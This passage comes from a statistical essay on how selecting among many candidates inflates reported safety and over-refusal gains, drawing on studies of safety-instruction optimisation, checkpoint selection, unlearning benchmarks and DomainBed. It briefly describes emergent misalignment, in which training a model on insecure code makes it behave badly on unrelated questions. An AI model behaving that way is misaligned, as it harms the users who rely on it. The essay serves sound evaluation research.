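Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, shows the same effect in a small numerical example. He took a fixed set of solutions with two objectives, added noise to their scores, and considered users who each choose by a different weighted sum of those scores. As the noise increased twentyfold, the chosen solutions' average score appeared to improve from 12.75 to 7.06 (lower is better), but their true average score worsened from 12.96 to 13.41.

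The other rule is to pick the safest model that meets a capability floor, such as "an ORR no higher than the baseline's". A candidate whose true capability is exactly at the floor passes half the time, when its measurement error is favourable. If the error is normally distributed, it averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors in those cases, so the candidate's measured capability is too high by that amount on average. In the example, this is 3.1 points of ORR. If the floor were an MMLU score near 70%, it would be only 0.3 points, because MMLU has many more questions.

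The rule also inflates safety, but only by the expected maximum over the candidates that pass. If all 16 are exactly at the floor, about eight pass, and the one that appears safest looks 4.9 points better on ASR than it is. A loose floor lets nearly every candidate through, so safety is inflated by close to the 6.1 points expected from a search on safety alone. With a strict floor, fewer candidates pass, but each needs more luck to do so. A candidate whose true capability is one standard error below the floor has its capability overstated by 1.5 standard errors when it passes, so a real loss appears as a small gain. Feurer and colleagues quote an earlier warning about noisy constraints, that "the best feasible observation might be infeasible in practice".

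The table gives the expected inflation for the 16 equal candidates under each rule.

| Rule | ASR (points) | ORR (points) | Total (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest model, ignoring ORR | 6.1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Best sum of standardised gains | 4.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Safest model with an ORR of 19% or less | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Selecting on two metrics spreads the inflation across both and increases the total. A team that selects on safety alone gets an unbiased estimate of ORR, which shows any loss of helpfulness. If the team also selects on ORR, it loses that independent check.

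### A real search of this size

The example closely follows the design of *The Safety Operator*, which optimises the safety instruction given to a small model, Gemma 3 1B. Each split of the data had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with a baseline ASR of about 14–15% and a baseline ORR of about 18–19%. *The Safety Operator* tested 16 values of a weight that discourages the instruction from affecting harmless requests. Low values produced an ASR below 2% and an ORR above 50%, while high values returned the model to near its baseline.

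The researchers took every checkpoint that looked better than the baseline on both axes and scored it again on a separate set of prompts, so their claim did not rest on the scores used to select the checkpoints. If all of these checkpoints were equal to the baseline, about a quarter should look better on both axes again. For two of the optimisation methods, 10 of 11 did, which is good evidence of real improvement, though checkpoints from the same run are too alike to count as 11 independent tests. For a third method, which searched for readable text, only 31 of 65 did. This is still more than a quarter, but over half of the apparent improvements on both axes failed to repeat.

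For one method, the strongest candidate cut ASR by 3.9 points and ORR by 4.0 points on the separate prompts. Gains of that size would have been weak evidence on the prompts used for selection, because the best of 16 equal candidates can be expected to show slightly larger gains there by chance. They are much stronger evidence on the separate prompts, although they are still somewhat inflated if the researchers identified the strongest candidate by its scores on those prompts.

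A method also counts as dominant however small its gains are. The best readable instruction lowered ASR by 3.0 points and ORR by 0.8, so it counts as an improvement on both metrics. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in ORR runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 7.9.

### Where the calculation overstates the problem

The point estimates of inflation assume that each model's errors are independent of the others'. But a team usually scores all its candidates on the same prompts, and candidates built from one base model tend to fail on the same ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often different models failed to refuse each prompt. After correction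 for sampling noise, the correlation was 0.984 for two models that shared a base model and differed only in the seed of their later training, and 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

At a correlation of 0.984, most of the error from the choice of prompts cancels when a team compares two models. The remaining error is about 13% of what it would be if the models had unrelated weaknesses, or 43% at a correlation of 0.811. The randomness of individual answers does not cancel, and candidates trained with different hyperparameters will be less alike than these pairs. Even so, the inflation of 4.3 and 4.9 points is probably too high for a search around one base model. The inflation would halve to 2.2 and 2.4 points if the total errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.75.

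However, shared errors of this kind don't reduce the chance of a false winner, because they leave the ranking unchanged. If the baseline and all the candidates share their errors to the same degree, the team still finds a false winner among 16 candidates 80% of the time, but the winner's margin is smaller.

The chance of a false winner falls if the candidates resemble each other more than they resemble the baseline. Neighbouring checkpoints, for example, tend to beat the baseline together or not at all. In the extreme case, 16 candidates with identical answers count as one, and the chance drops from 80% to 25%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues similarly that because image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, researchers can reuse the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, far more often than the standard bound for independent errors suggests.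 Under one assumption about how the mistakes overlap, the paper calculates that researchers could test 100 million models without overfitting. But ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images, so this result does not carry over to a benchmark of 100 prompts.

Many candidates are also truly worse than the baseline. A candidate that is one standard error worse on both axes has only a 2.5% chance of appearing to dominate an exactly known baseline, but a search over 16 such candidates produces a false winner a third of the time. If all 16 are two standard errors worse on both axes, the search produces a false winner less than 1% of the time.

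### Where it understates the problem

The formulas require the number of candidates that a team actually scored, which papers rarely report in full. *The Safety Operator* describes 16 settings per method, but its researchers scored many checkpoints for each setting, and 65 checkpoints from one method looked better on both axes. They had also used the same evaluation split to choose the learning rate and other defaults. The paper discloses these details, so a reader can see that 16 is too low. Readers can't make that correction when a paper leaves out early experiments or abandoned settings. If a reported search of 16 actually covered 100 independent candidates, the chance of a false winner was 95% instead of 80%.

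Being able to choose which benchmarks to report makes apparent dominance more likely, even when no more models are tested. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* uses three benchmarks for safety and three for over-refusal, which makes nine possible scatter plots. Suppose a team has one candidate that is truly equal to the baseline and can publish any one of the nine plots. If the benchmark results are independent, the candidate has a 7/8 chance of beating the baseline on at least one safety benchmark, and the same chance for over-refusal. The team then has a 77% chance of finding a plot in which the candidate appears to dominate, up from 25% with one benchmark per axis.

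*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* avoids this problem by reporting all six benchmarks. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also avoids it, comparing methods on five over-refusal benchmarks and repeating the training with five seeds. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, its method GOAL beat ordinary fine-tuning and the strongest rival on all five benchmarks. Such a consistent result is much harder to get by luck than a win on one chosen benchmark. Benchmarks for the same axis are also not interchangeable. In *SSP-Bench*, models' scores on XSTest correlated weakly and negatively with their scores on the paper's own over-refusal test, so swapping one for the other could change which method looks best.

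Candidates may also be unequal. A search for a better tradeoff usually produces models that are truly safer but less helpful than the baseline, and such a model needs luck only on helpfulness to appear to dominate. If its true ASR is far below the baseline's but its true ORR is one standard error (3.9 points) higher, it has a 16% chance of appearing to dominate a baseline whose rates are known exactly. With 16 independent candidates like this, there is a 94% chance that at least one will appear to dominate. A paper reporting that model would be wrong to claim that its real safety gain came with no loss of helpfulness.

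*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2022) proves that, with enough data, every truly optimal tradeoff has a close match among the models that look optimal, but a model that looks optimal need not be close to any true optimum. Compared with any given truly optimal model, it is only guaranteed to be nearly as good on at least one metric. A model can therefore look optimal because it is truly safe and scored well on helpfulness by luck.

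## Choosing among training checkpoints

A search over 16 candidates can be done with a single training run, because each saved checkpoint can be a candidate. Scoring a checkpoint on a few hundred prompts takes far less compute than training another model. A team that scores a 250-step run every five steps has about 50 candidates, all with the same hyperparameters, and could truthfully describe a single run in its paper.

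### Why checkpoints differ on both axes

Safety and capability change at different rates during training, so the last checkpoint may not be best on both, and researchers have to choose one. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that accuracy on the fine-tuning task rose throughout training for nearly all models and tasks, while safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved. The same run can therefore appear to damage safety or leave it intact, depending on when the researchers stop.

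Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In each of the seven runs where this happened, they looked for the last checkpoint that showed no statistically significant loss of alignment compared with a model trained on secure code. On average, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by that checkpoint.

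The difference in timing is probably real, but the individual stopping points are less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same alignment benchmark to find each stopping point and to judge the model there. They also required only that any loss not be statistically significant, which is lenient because noisy scores let more checkpoints pass. The stopping point also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 in one run and step 12 in the other, so stopping both at step 24 would have meant training the second past the onset of misalignment.

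The best compromises don't reliably come at one stage of training either. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power as a value, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, and scored six checkpoints from each run. Their axes were the gain on the target value and a "tax" that measures how strongly the model's values shift together, rather than safety and capability. Five of the 12 checkpoints lay on the frontier for their own training method: one early in training, two midway and two late.

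Being on the frontier means little with so few points. If the two scores were unrelated, an average of 2.45 out of six checkpoints would be on the frontier, and the two runs had three and two. The early checkpoint qualified because it had the lowest tax in its run, although its gain of −0.005 shows that training had not yet achieved anything. It is no longer on the frontier when the two runs are pooled, because a checkpoint from the other run beats it on both axes. Still, no fixed rule such as "take the last checkpoint" would have found all the frontier points. A team that wants a frontier checkpoint has to look at the scores to choose it, which introduces selection bias.

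### A search with a separate test split

*The Safety Operator*, the study that optimises a model's safety instruction, comes mostly from Google researchers and documents such a search in unusual detail. The researchers compare the model's internal activations with and without the instruction and summarise the instruction's effect on a request as a number $\lambda$, which is close to 1 when the effect is negligible. They then adjust the instruction to minimise

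$$L = -E_{\text{harmful}}\left[\lambda^2\right] + \rho\, E_{\text{harmless}}\left[(1-\lambda^2)^2\right]$$

The first term strengthens the instruction's effect on harmful requests, and the second pushes its effect on harmless ones towards zero. The suppression weight $\rho$ sets the balance between them.

JailbreakBench, the source of the prompts, has only 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, too few to divide between training, choosing checkpoints (the evaluation split) and final scores (the test split). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 more pairs and divided the 300 into three equal splits. When they divided the pairs at random, the baseline's ASR differed by up to 5.2 points between splits and its ORR by up to 8.0, so they swapped pairs until the splits matched in topic and difficulty.

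They tried 16 values of $\rho$, from 0 to 5,000, in each of four variants of the method. During training, they scored checkpoints on the evaluation split, using only one answer per prompt and one grader verdict per answer. They kept every checkpoint that beat the original instruction on both rates and rescored it on the test split, with five answers per prompt and five verdicts per answer.

In the variant that searched for readable text, the researchers screened 747 checkpoints and kept 65. If all 747 had equaled the baseline, about 187 should have qualified by luck, so most of the 747 must have been truly worse on at least one rate.

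The table shows how many candidates again had lower rates than the baseline on both axes. It includes a repeat of the experiment with a much longer safety instruction.

| What the search changes | Short instruction | Long instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction, as free numerical vectors | 10 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| A suffix of arbitrary tokens | 10 of 11 | 3 of 18 |
| A roughly readable suffix | 31 of 65 | 5 of 16 |
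| A suffix of free numerical vectors | none qualified | 1 of 11 |
| Total | 51 of 87 | 10 of 53 |

### How strong the evidence is

The short-instruction counts are well above the one in four expected if no candidate truly differed from the baseline. At that rate, 11 independent candidates would have about a 1 in 120,000 chance of at least 10 successes.

But the candidates are not independent. The 11 whole-instruction candidates come from only five runs. Five of them come from the same run, between steps 225 and 249, and are so few updates apart that they are nearly the same instruction. Every candidate held up in four of the five runs, which has a chance of 1 in 64 if we count each run as one trial. The 11 token suffixes come from seven runs, and every candidate held up in six of them, which has a chance of about 1 in 745. This is still good evidence of real improvement, but far weaker than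 if all the candidates were independent.

The similarity of neighbouring checkpoints depends on the method. Small changes to numerical vectors change a model's behaviour smoothly, whereas replacing a token can change it abruptly. Two of the token suffixes were only five steps apart in one run, but their test ASRs were 12.2% and 16.6%. Only the first beat the baseline on both rates.

The readable suffixes are a weaker case. Their success rate of 48% is about what we would expect if every candidate were truly better on one rate and no different on the other. Of the 31 candidates that held up, nine lowered ASR by less than 0.6 points, one of them by only 0.01.

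All these comparisons also use the same baseline score, which has a standard error of about 0.6 points on each rate. The baseline scored 13.8% on ASR and 19.6% on ORR in the run used for the comparisons, but 14.6% and 18.9% in another run on the same test prompts. If the second run were the baseline, at least five of the 31 would no longer count as improvements because of its lower ORR, although some others might qualify because of its higher ASR.

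*The Safety Operator* also measures a method's reliability by the share of its candidates that hold up. It contrasts 91% (10 of 11) for its own method with 64% (88 of 137) for DRO, an earlier method that also optimises the instruction as numerical vectors. Eleven candidates are too few to support that contrast. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would start at 59%, below DRO's 64%. The share also doesn't measure the size of the gains. DRO's were larger, as the paper acknowledges. One DRO checkpoint lowered ASR by 4.9 points and ORR by 8.9.

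### Choosing again on the test split

The researchers rescored every candidate on the test data, so selection on the evaluation split does not bias the test counts. But they then used the test scores to pick the "strongest candidate" in each variant, which is a new selection on data meant only for reporting. For the whole-instruction variant, this candidate is the checkpoint that lowered ASR by 3.9 points and ORR by 4.0.

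Across all 11 candidates, ASR fell by an average of 2.0 points and ORR by 1.8, about half the headline figures. For the token suffixes, the strongest candidate gained 2.8 and 3.6 points, compared with averages of 1.4 and 1.7. Some of the strongest candidate's lead is probably real, because the candidates came from different settings. But the randomness of the model's answers alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the 11 candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the scores of the one with the best total would overstate its gains by about 1.3 points on each axis. The strongest candidate's true gains therefore probably lie between its scores and the averages.

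The researchers could have avoided this by choosing the strongest candidate on the evaluation split and then reporting its test score, whatever it was. They did publish the scores of all 11 candidates, which at least lets readers calculate the averages. On a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, they tested 606 whole-instruction candidates, of which 380 held up, but the results table lists only the best one at each weight. The DRO table does the same for its 137 candidates. Because these tables show lucky choices from dozens of checkpoints, they are a poor guide to how a typical checkpoint performs.

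### What the confidence intervals leave out

The paper's 95% intervals come from the five sets of answers. For each set, the researchers subtract the baseline's rate from the candidate's, and then they calculate

$$\bar d \pm 2.776\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{5}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the five differences. The prompts are the same all five times, so the interval covers the randomness of the model's answers but not the choice of prompts. *The Safety Operator* states this openly and argues that the separate test split takes care of new prompts.

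Testing the chosen checkpoint on a separate split removes the bias from choosing a winner, but a result on 100 prompts still has sampling error. Suppose that the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and that a candidate lowers the attack success rate by four points. If four prompts changed from compliance to refusal and none changed the other way, the standard error from the choice of prompts is about 2 points, and the 95% interval barely excludes zero. If 12 prompts changed to refusal and eight changed to compliance, the fall is still four points, but the standard error is about 4.5 points and the interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 5.

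Even with the narrower intervals, only two of the 87 short-instruction candidates had statistically significant gains on both rates. Those two are the "strongest" candidates of their variants, so selection inflates their apparent significance too.

### Where the improvements disappeared

With the long instruction (275 words instead of 32), only 10 of 53 tested candidates held up, fewer than the one in four expected from candidates no better than the baseline. *The Safety Operator* describes this as overfitting to the evaluation split. When the search could alter all of the instruction's roughly 380 vectors, six of the eight candidates raised ORR on the test split by 17 to 45 points.

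The token suffixes failed in the opposite direction. According to the paper's text, ASR rose for all 18, but its table shows that it fell for three. All 18 lowered ORR by 8 to 22 points. These candidates had mostly moved along the tradeoff, refusing less and complying more, and the evaluation split had hidden the loss of safety.

It could do so because the baseline's ASR there was only 1.2%, compared with 4.6% on the test split. (The researchers had balanced the splits for the short instruction.) A candidate qualified with at most about one successful attack in 100 answers. A candidate with a true ASR of 5% would achieve that about 4% of the time, so among 750 such checkpoints, about 28 would pass by luck. Screening with several answers per prompt would have removed some of them, but not those that passed because the evaluation prompts happened to suit them.

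The researchers also tested the 97 short-instruction candidates, including the ten near misses from the fourth variant, on two outside benchmarks. AdvBench has only harmful requests, and 71 of the 97 candidates had a lower ASR on it than the baseline, three of them significantly. About half would have a lower ASR by chance, so this modestly supports a real gain in safety.

On XSTest, which measures both rates, only six of the 97 candidates improved on both. None of the 11 whole-instruction candidates did, even though ten had kept their improvements on the test split. All 11 raised refusals of harmless prompts by at least 5.6 points. The original instruction's ASR on XSTest was only 1.1%, which left little room to improve safety but does not explain the extra refusals.

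This failure is different from selection bias. The test and evaluation splits came from the same sources, and the researchers had deliberately matched them. Testing on fresh prompts of that kind can show that a gain was not luck, but not that it extends to other kinds of prompts.

### When the bias is small

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers to withstand an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake. They measured robust error, the share of test images that a model gets wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, robust error fell to 43.2% during training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, so choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last one lowered it by 8.2 percentage points.

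Researchers in the field had often chosen checkpoints using the test set. To measure how much this lowered the reported error, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint from another run. That checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Part of this 0.2-point gap may exist because choosing with fewer images led to a worse checkpoint, so the selection bias in this run was probably smaller than 0.2 points.

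Several conditions kept the selection bias small. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 3.5 for an attack success rate of 14% on 100 prompts. All the checkpoints were tested on the same images, so comparisons between them cancelled much of that error. The differences between early, middle and late checkpoints were also large and smooth, so chance had little effect on which one scored best.

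Choosing checkpoints on the test set still distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, then a leading method, appeared clearly better than ordinary adversarial training because only TRADES had been stopped at its best checkpoint. Its reported robust error was 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, they got 44.1% at the best checkpoint on the test set and 50.6% at the end of training. Ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3% when they chose its checkpoint the same way.

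The chosen checkpoint's score may be accurate but not typical of the method, as with a lucky training seed. When Rice and colleagues added extra images labelled by another model, robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five passes, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, while the best checkpoint had 40.2%. On 10,000 images, swings of that size are mostly real changes in the model. The 40.2% is therefore probably close to that checkpoint's true error, but a team that repeated the training and used the final checkpoint should expect an error nearer 47%.

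Checkpoints of a fine-tuned language model often lack the large differences that made the choice easy for Rice and colleagues. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run. But in 60 runs on mathematics problems, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points on separate test questions (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Choosing by validation loss, a common alternative, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last.

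Noise alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose 11 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% on 500 questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The best and worst would still score about 3.5 points apart on average. A team that reported the best one would appear to have improved on the last checkpoint when it had not. Chang, Zhang and Wu call this inflation "same-item optimism". To measure it, they use half the test questions to choose a checkpoint, then compare its gain over the last checkpoint on that half with its gain on the other half.

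Other evidence points to unstable checkpoint choices late in training. In *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, Xu, Li and Salas (2026) repeatedly drew 500 to 800 questions from a set of about 2,400 and ranked a model's checkpoints by their mean scores. The consistency of the top choice was 0.38, but it rose to 0.82 when the judge ranked several checkpoints' answers to each question side by side, which suggests much of the instability came from inconsistent scoring.

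But language models do not always have this problem. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* used repeated half-splits and found no sign of inflated scores. In one of its seven settings, however, the researchers published step 25 instead of step 125, which was chosen more often, because step 25 gave broader answers. That preference is reasonable, but the cross-validation could not check it.

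A team can judge which situation it is in by comparing the chosen checkpoint's lead with the variation between neighbouring checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation over a run's final checkpoints correlates closely with the noise from random initialisation (R² = 0.82) and from the order of the training data (R² = 0.86). Measuring this variation requires no extra training. If the chosen checkpoint leads by several times this amount on both safety and capability, luck probably played little part in the choice. If the lead is smaller, the last checkpoint is safer to report, provided the team decided to use it before seeing the scores.

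## Choosing hyperparameters and benchmarks

A team has usually chosen a training run before it chooses a checkpoint. The standard way to set hyperparameters is a grid search, in which the team lists a few values for each hyperparameter, trains a model with every combination and keeps the best. If the search optimises the same pair of scores that the results table reports, every combination is a candidate, and keeping the best one introduces selection bias.

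Research on machine unlearning shows this clearly, because both axes are routinely used for tuning. Unlearning means training a model to lose the knowledge in a "forget set" while keeping the knowledge in a "retain set". For hazardous knowledge, the usual test is WMDP, a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Lower accuracy is better, and a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. MMLU is usually the capability axis. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) points out that unlearning has two competing objectives, while ordinary tuning has a more unified one, and attributes much of the practical burden of unlearning to repeated tuning.

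### The 95% rule

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReGLU, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights. The add-on starts in directions where the model's activations vary strongly on forget texts and weakly on retain texts. A penalty then keeps it away from the directions that the retain texts use most.

For WMDP, they discarded every setting whose MMLU accuracy was below 95% of the original model's, then chose the remaining setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy. They list three learning rates and three penalty strengths, and their chosen settings also use two values of a third hyperparameter, so a full grid would have had at least 18 combinations. The table shows some of the results for Zephyr-7B with gradient difference (GD), a training loss that pushes the model away from forget texts and towards retain texts. VILA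 is the strongest competing method in this group.

| Method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.5 | 54.6 |
| GD alone | 58.0 | 37.3 | 47.7 |
| GD with VILA | 49.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| GD with ReGLU | 41.8 | 28.4 | 35.1 |

The models trained on separate texts, not on the WMDP questions. But Xiao and colleagues used WMDP accuracy to select the settings, and they name no separate set of questions for making that choice. As they describe it, each ReGLU score is the lowest in the grid among the settings that passed the MMLU test.

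WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so these scores have standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.0 points. If 18 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 2.5 points better than it is on biology and 1.8 points better on cybersecurity. The real bias is probably smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same questions and some are truly worse.

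ReGLU's 7.5-point lead over VILA on biology is therefore too large for this kind of luck to explain. On cybersecurity, VILA leads by 1.5 points, and a version of ReGLU without the penalty scored 25.8%, better than the full method. Differences this small near the guessing rate are weak evidence of which method is better.

The three-point lead in the average is less certain. Xiao and colleagues searched every method's hyperparameters under the same rule, which should cancel much of the bias, but they don't list the rivals' grids. Two of the three hyperparameters in ReGLU's grid are specific to ReGLU. A rival with the same three learning rates and nothing else to tune would have had three configurations to choose from instead of 18, and about one point of the lead could then be luck.

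The average also combines scores from two different models, because the chosen learning rate was 0.00001 for biology and 0.00003 for cybersecurity. Each model had its own allowance for lost capability. A developer who wants to remove both kinds of knowledge from one model can't tell from these results how much MMLU accuracy it would lose.

### What the floor lets through

Zephyr-7B scores 58.7% on MMLU (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*), so a 95% floor allows a loss of 2.9 points. (Settings can pass any capability floor by luck, but that matters little here because MMLU is so large.) Nothing in a search for the lowest WMDP score favors settings that use less of this allowance. Xiao and colleagues treat all passing methods as comparable in capability and report only their forgetting scores, so readers can't tell whether one method used more of the allowance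 than another.

The rule also misses damage that MMLU doesn't measure. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write 100 harmless expert-level questions in each of two fields, on topics close to the hazardous ones. They tested RMU, a widely used method that scrambles the model's activations on forget texts. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy by about one point on MMLU, but from 98% to 47% on the harmless biology questions. No human expert checked the biology questions, but the original model answered nearly all of them correctly, and a 51-point drop is far outside the sampling error.

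Still, a written floor is better than none. Diamant and colleagues looked for settings that gave the sharpest fall in WMDP accuracy with minimal loss on MMLU, but they didn't specify how much loss counted as minimal. The cybersecurity setting they chose for RMU on Llama-3-8B cut MMLU accuracy from 60.1% to 23.0%, which is no better than guessing. The 95% rule would have rejected that setting. Of the five methods they tested on two models, only RMU on Zephyr-7B would have passed.

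### When the test set is the target

Unlearning is arguably an exception to the usual ban on tuning with test data. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built a common framework for three unlearning benchmarks. For two of these, TOFU (questions about 200 invented authors) and MUSE (books and news articles), they argue that tuning on the forget set is "a permissible approach to ensure thorough forgetting before deployment". A developer asked to delete particular records knows which ones they are, so checking the model against them and adjusting the training is part of the job.

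Sampling theory supports this. If a test covers $n$ items from a population of $N$, the usual standard error is multiplied by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

When the test covers the whole population, $n = N$ and the choice of items adds no error. For example, one TOFU task is to forget 400 question–answer pairs. If the developer has to remove only those pairs and tests on all of them, only randomness in the answers and the scoring can make the winning method look better than it is.

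WMDP's questions, by contrast, are a sample of a much larger body of hazardous knowledge, and nobody expects an attacker to ask them word for word. Jailbreak benchmarks likewise stand in for future requests. In both cases $N$ is practically unlimited, so the factor is close to 1 and the selection bias is close to its full size. Dorna and colleagues make their argument only for TOFU and MUSE, and they classify WMDP as a task without a defined set of texts to forget. Their argument therefore doesn't justify ReGLU's use of WMDP.

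Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, make a similar distinction for models that handle both images and text. They accept that testing on the training data may be adequate if the target is an exact string, such as a password or a credit card number. But a concept such as Tokyo Tower can appear in many different photographs, so they hold some out for testing. Models that had apparently forgotten a concept often still recognised it in the held-out photographs.

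Even for a fixed target, the permission has limits. A developer usually wants to remove a fact, and users can ask about it in many ways, so the test questions are only a sample. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. The capability test is nearly always a sample too, because the model should keep everything else it knows. A paper that ranks methods also usually makes a claim about other deletion requests, and removing the fictional authors in TOFU is only one example.

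### Which scores should choose the model

Dorna and colleagues leave open whether the metrics used for selection must differ from those on the leaderboard. Their comparison of eight methods on TOFU shows why this is hard to settle. They tuned each method on the harmonic mean of two scores, which measure how little of the forget set the model remembers and how useful it remains. The final ranking added a third score, privacy, which is high if the unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the forget set. They left privacy out of the tuning because measuring it requires such a model, and a developer who had one would not need unlearning.

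The choice of metrics changed how the same checkpoints ranked. On the two tuning scores alone, GradDiff (gradient-difference loss) came first of eight methods with 0.87, and SimNPO came sixth with 0.49. When privacy was included, SimNPO came first with 0.53 and GradDiff came last with 0.009.

GradDiff forgot too much. A model that never saw the forget set can still guess some of the answers, so it scores only 0.31 for forgetting, while GradDiff scores 0.97. Unlearning aims to match this model, but it would score about 0.47 on the tuning objective, compared with GradDiff's 0.87. A search on this objective therefore favours settings that forget too much, and adding test questions would not fix that.

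Since privacy was not used in the selection, the tuning did not inflate the privacy scores. Tuning on separate metrics may lead to a setting that does badly on the one left out. This makes a method look worse than it could, but it doesn't make a method appear to win by luck.

Cost can also force researchers to tune on one metric and report another. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tuned each method on a cheap substitute score because a single pass of the final evaluation, which uses paraphrased questions and a judge model, cost about $180. The judge's errors therefore could not influence the choice of settings. However, if both metrics use the same items, the chosen settings may still score well on both because they happen to suit those items.

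Another approach is to hold one axis fixed. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) matches the methods' forgetting scores as closely as possible and then compares how much other capability each model has kept. Unlike the 95% rule, this doesn't seek an extreme forgetting score. But if several settings match equally well, choosing the most capable one still selects on the reported score. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, compare frontiers drawn from all the settings instead of choosing one best setting per method.

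### How DomainBed dealt with the problem

Researchers in computer vision faced a similar problem several years earlier. In domain generalization, a classifier trains on several kinds of image, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and must then recognise objects in a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Since the test domain is supposed to be unknown, there is no obvious dataset to use for choosing hyperparameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) noted that some researchers didn't explain how they chose theirs, so they might have used the test data.

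They responded by treating selection as part of the method. Choosing hyperparameters for an unseen domain requires an assumption about how that domain relates to the training data, and the methods are supposed to provide such assumptions. They therefore considered an algorithm incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" introduced a testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets. The study tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm on each test domain. It repeated the whole process three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that no comparison would depend on one lucky search. In total, it trained 45,900 networks.

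Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the earlier gains largely disappeared. Under each of three selection rules, no algorithm beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, for example scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Equal tuning only partly explains these higher scores, because they also used a larger network and more varied training images. They did not rule out that the rival methods would improve with the same changes.

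One of the three rules was an "oracle" that chose settings using data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not consider this a valid benchmark, but they allowed it for methods that had no selection rule yet, provided that researchers disclosed it and limited their access to the test domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) averaged 66.0% when they chose its settings on the training domains and 69.2% with the oracle. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% and 68.9%. Disclosure matters because comparing IRM with the oracle to ordinary training without it would show a gain of 2.2 points. When both methods used the same rule, IRM scored 1.0 point lower without the oracle and 0.3 points higher with it.

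Most of the oracle's advantage probably came from settings that really were better for the test domain, rather than from luck, because the oracle used one part of that domain's images to select settings and another to report results. The comparison was unfair because one method had information that the other didn't.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, later measured the gain from picking the setting with the highest test accuracy. Across four groups of test domains, the gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points. When the same setting had to be used for three test domains at once, it fell to between 0.04 and 0.72 points. They also found that DomainBed's protocol lets a team use test results to narrow its hyperparameter ranges before the official search begins. Under stricter rules, with ten settings per method, the algorithm SWAD still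 outperformed ordinary training in their own runs, averaging 69.0% against 65.7%.

### Fifty settings against one

A separate report set corrects the winner's score, but the comparison is still unfair if one method had a larger tuning budget. Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good. For each, the true ASR averages 40% across possible settings, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The benchmark has 200 prompts, so each measured score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The team tries 50 settings of the new method and one typical setting of the baseline.

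| Comparison | New method's ASR (%) | Baseline's ASR (%) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 settings against one, scored on the selection prompts | 28.9 | 40.0 | 11.1 |
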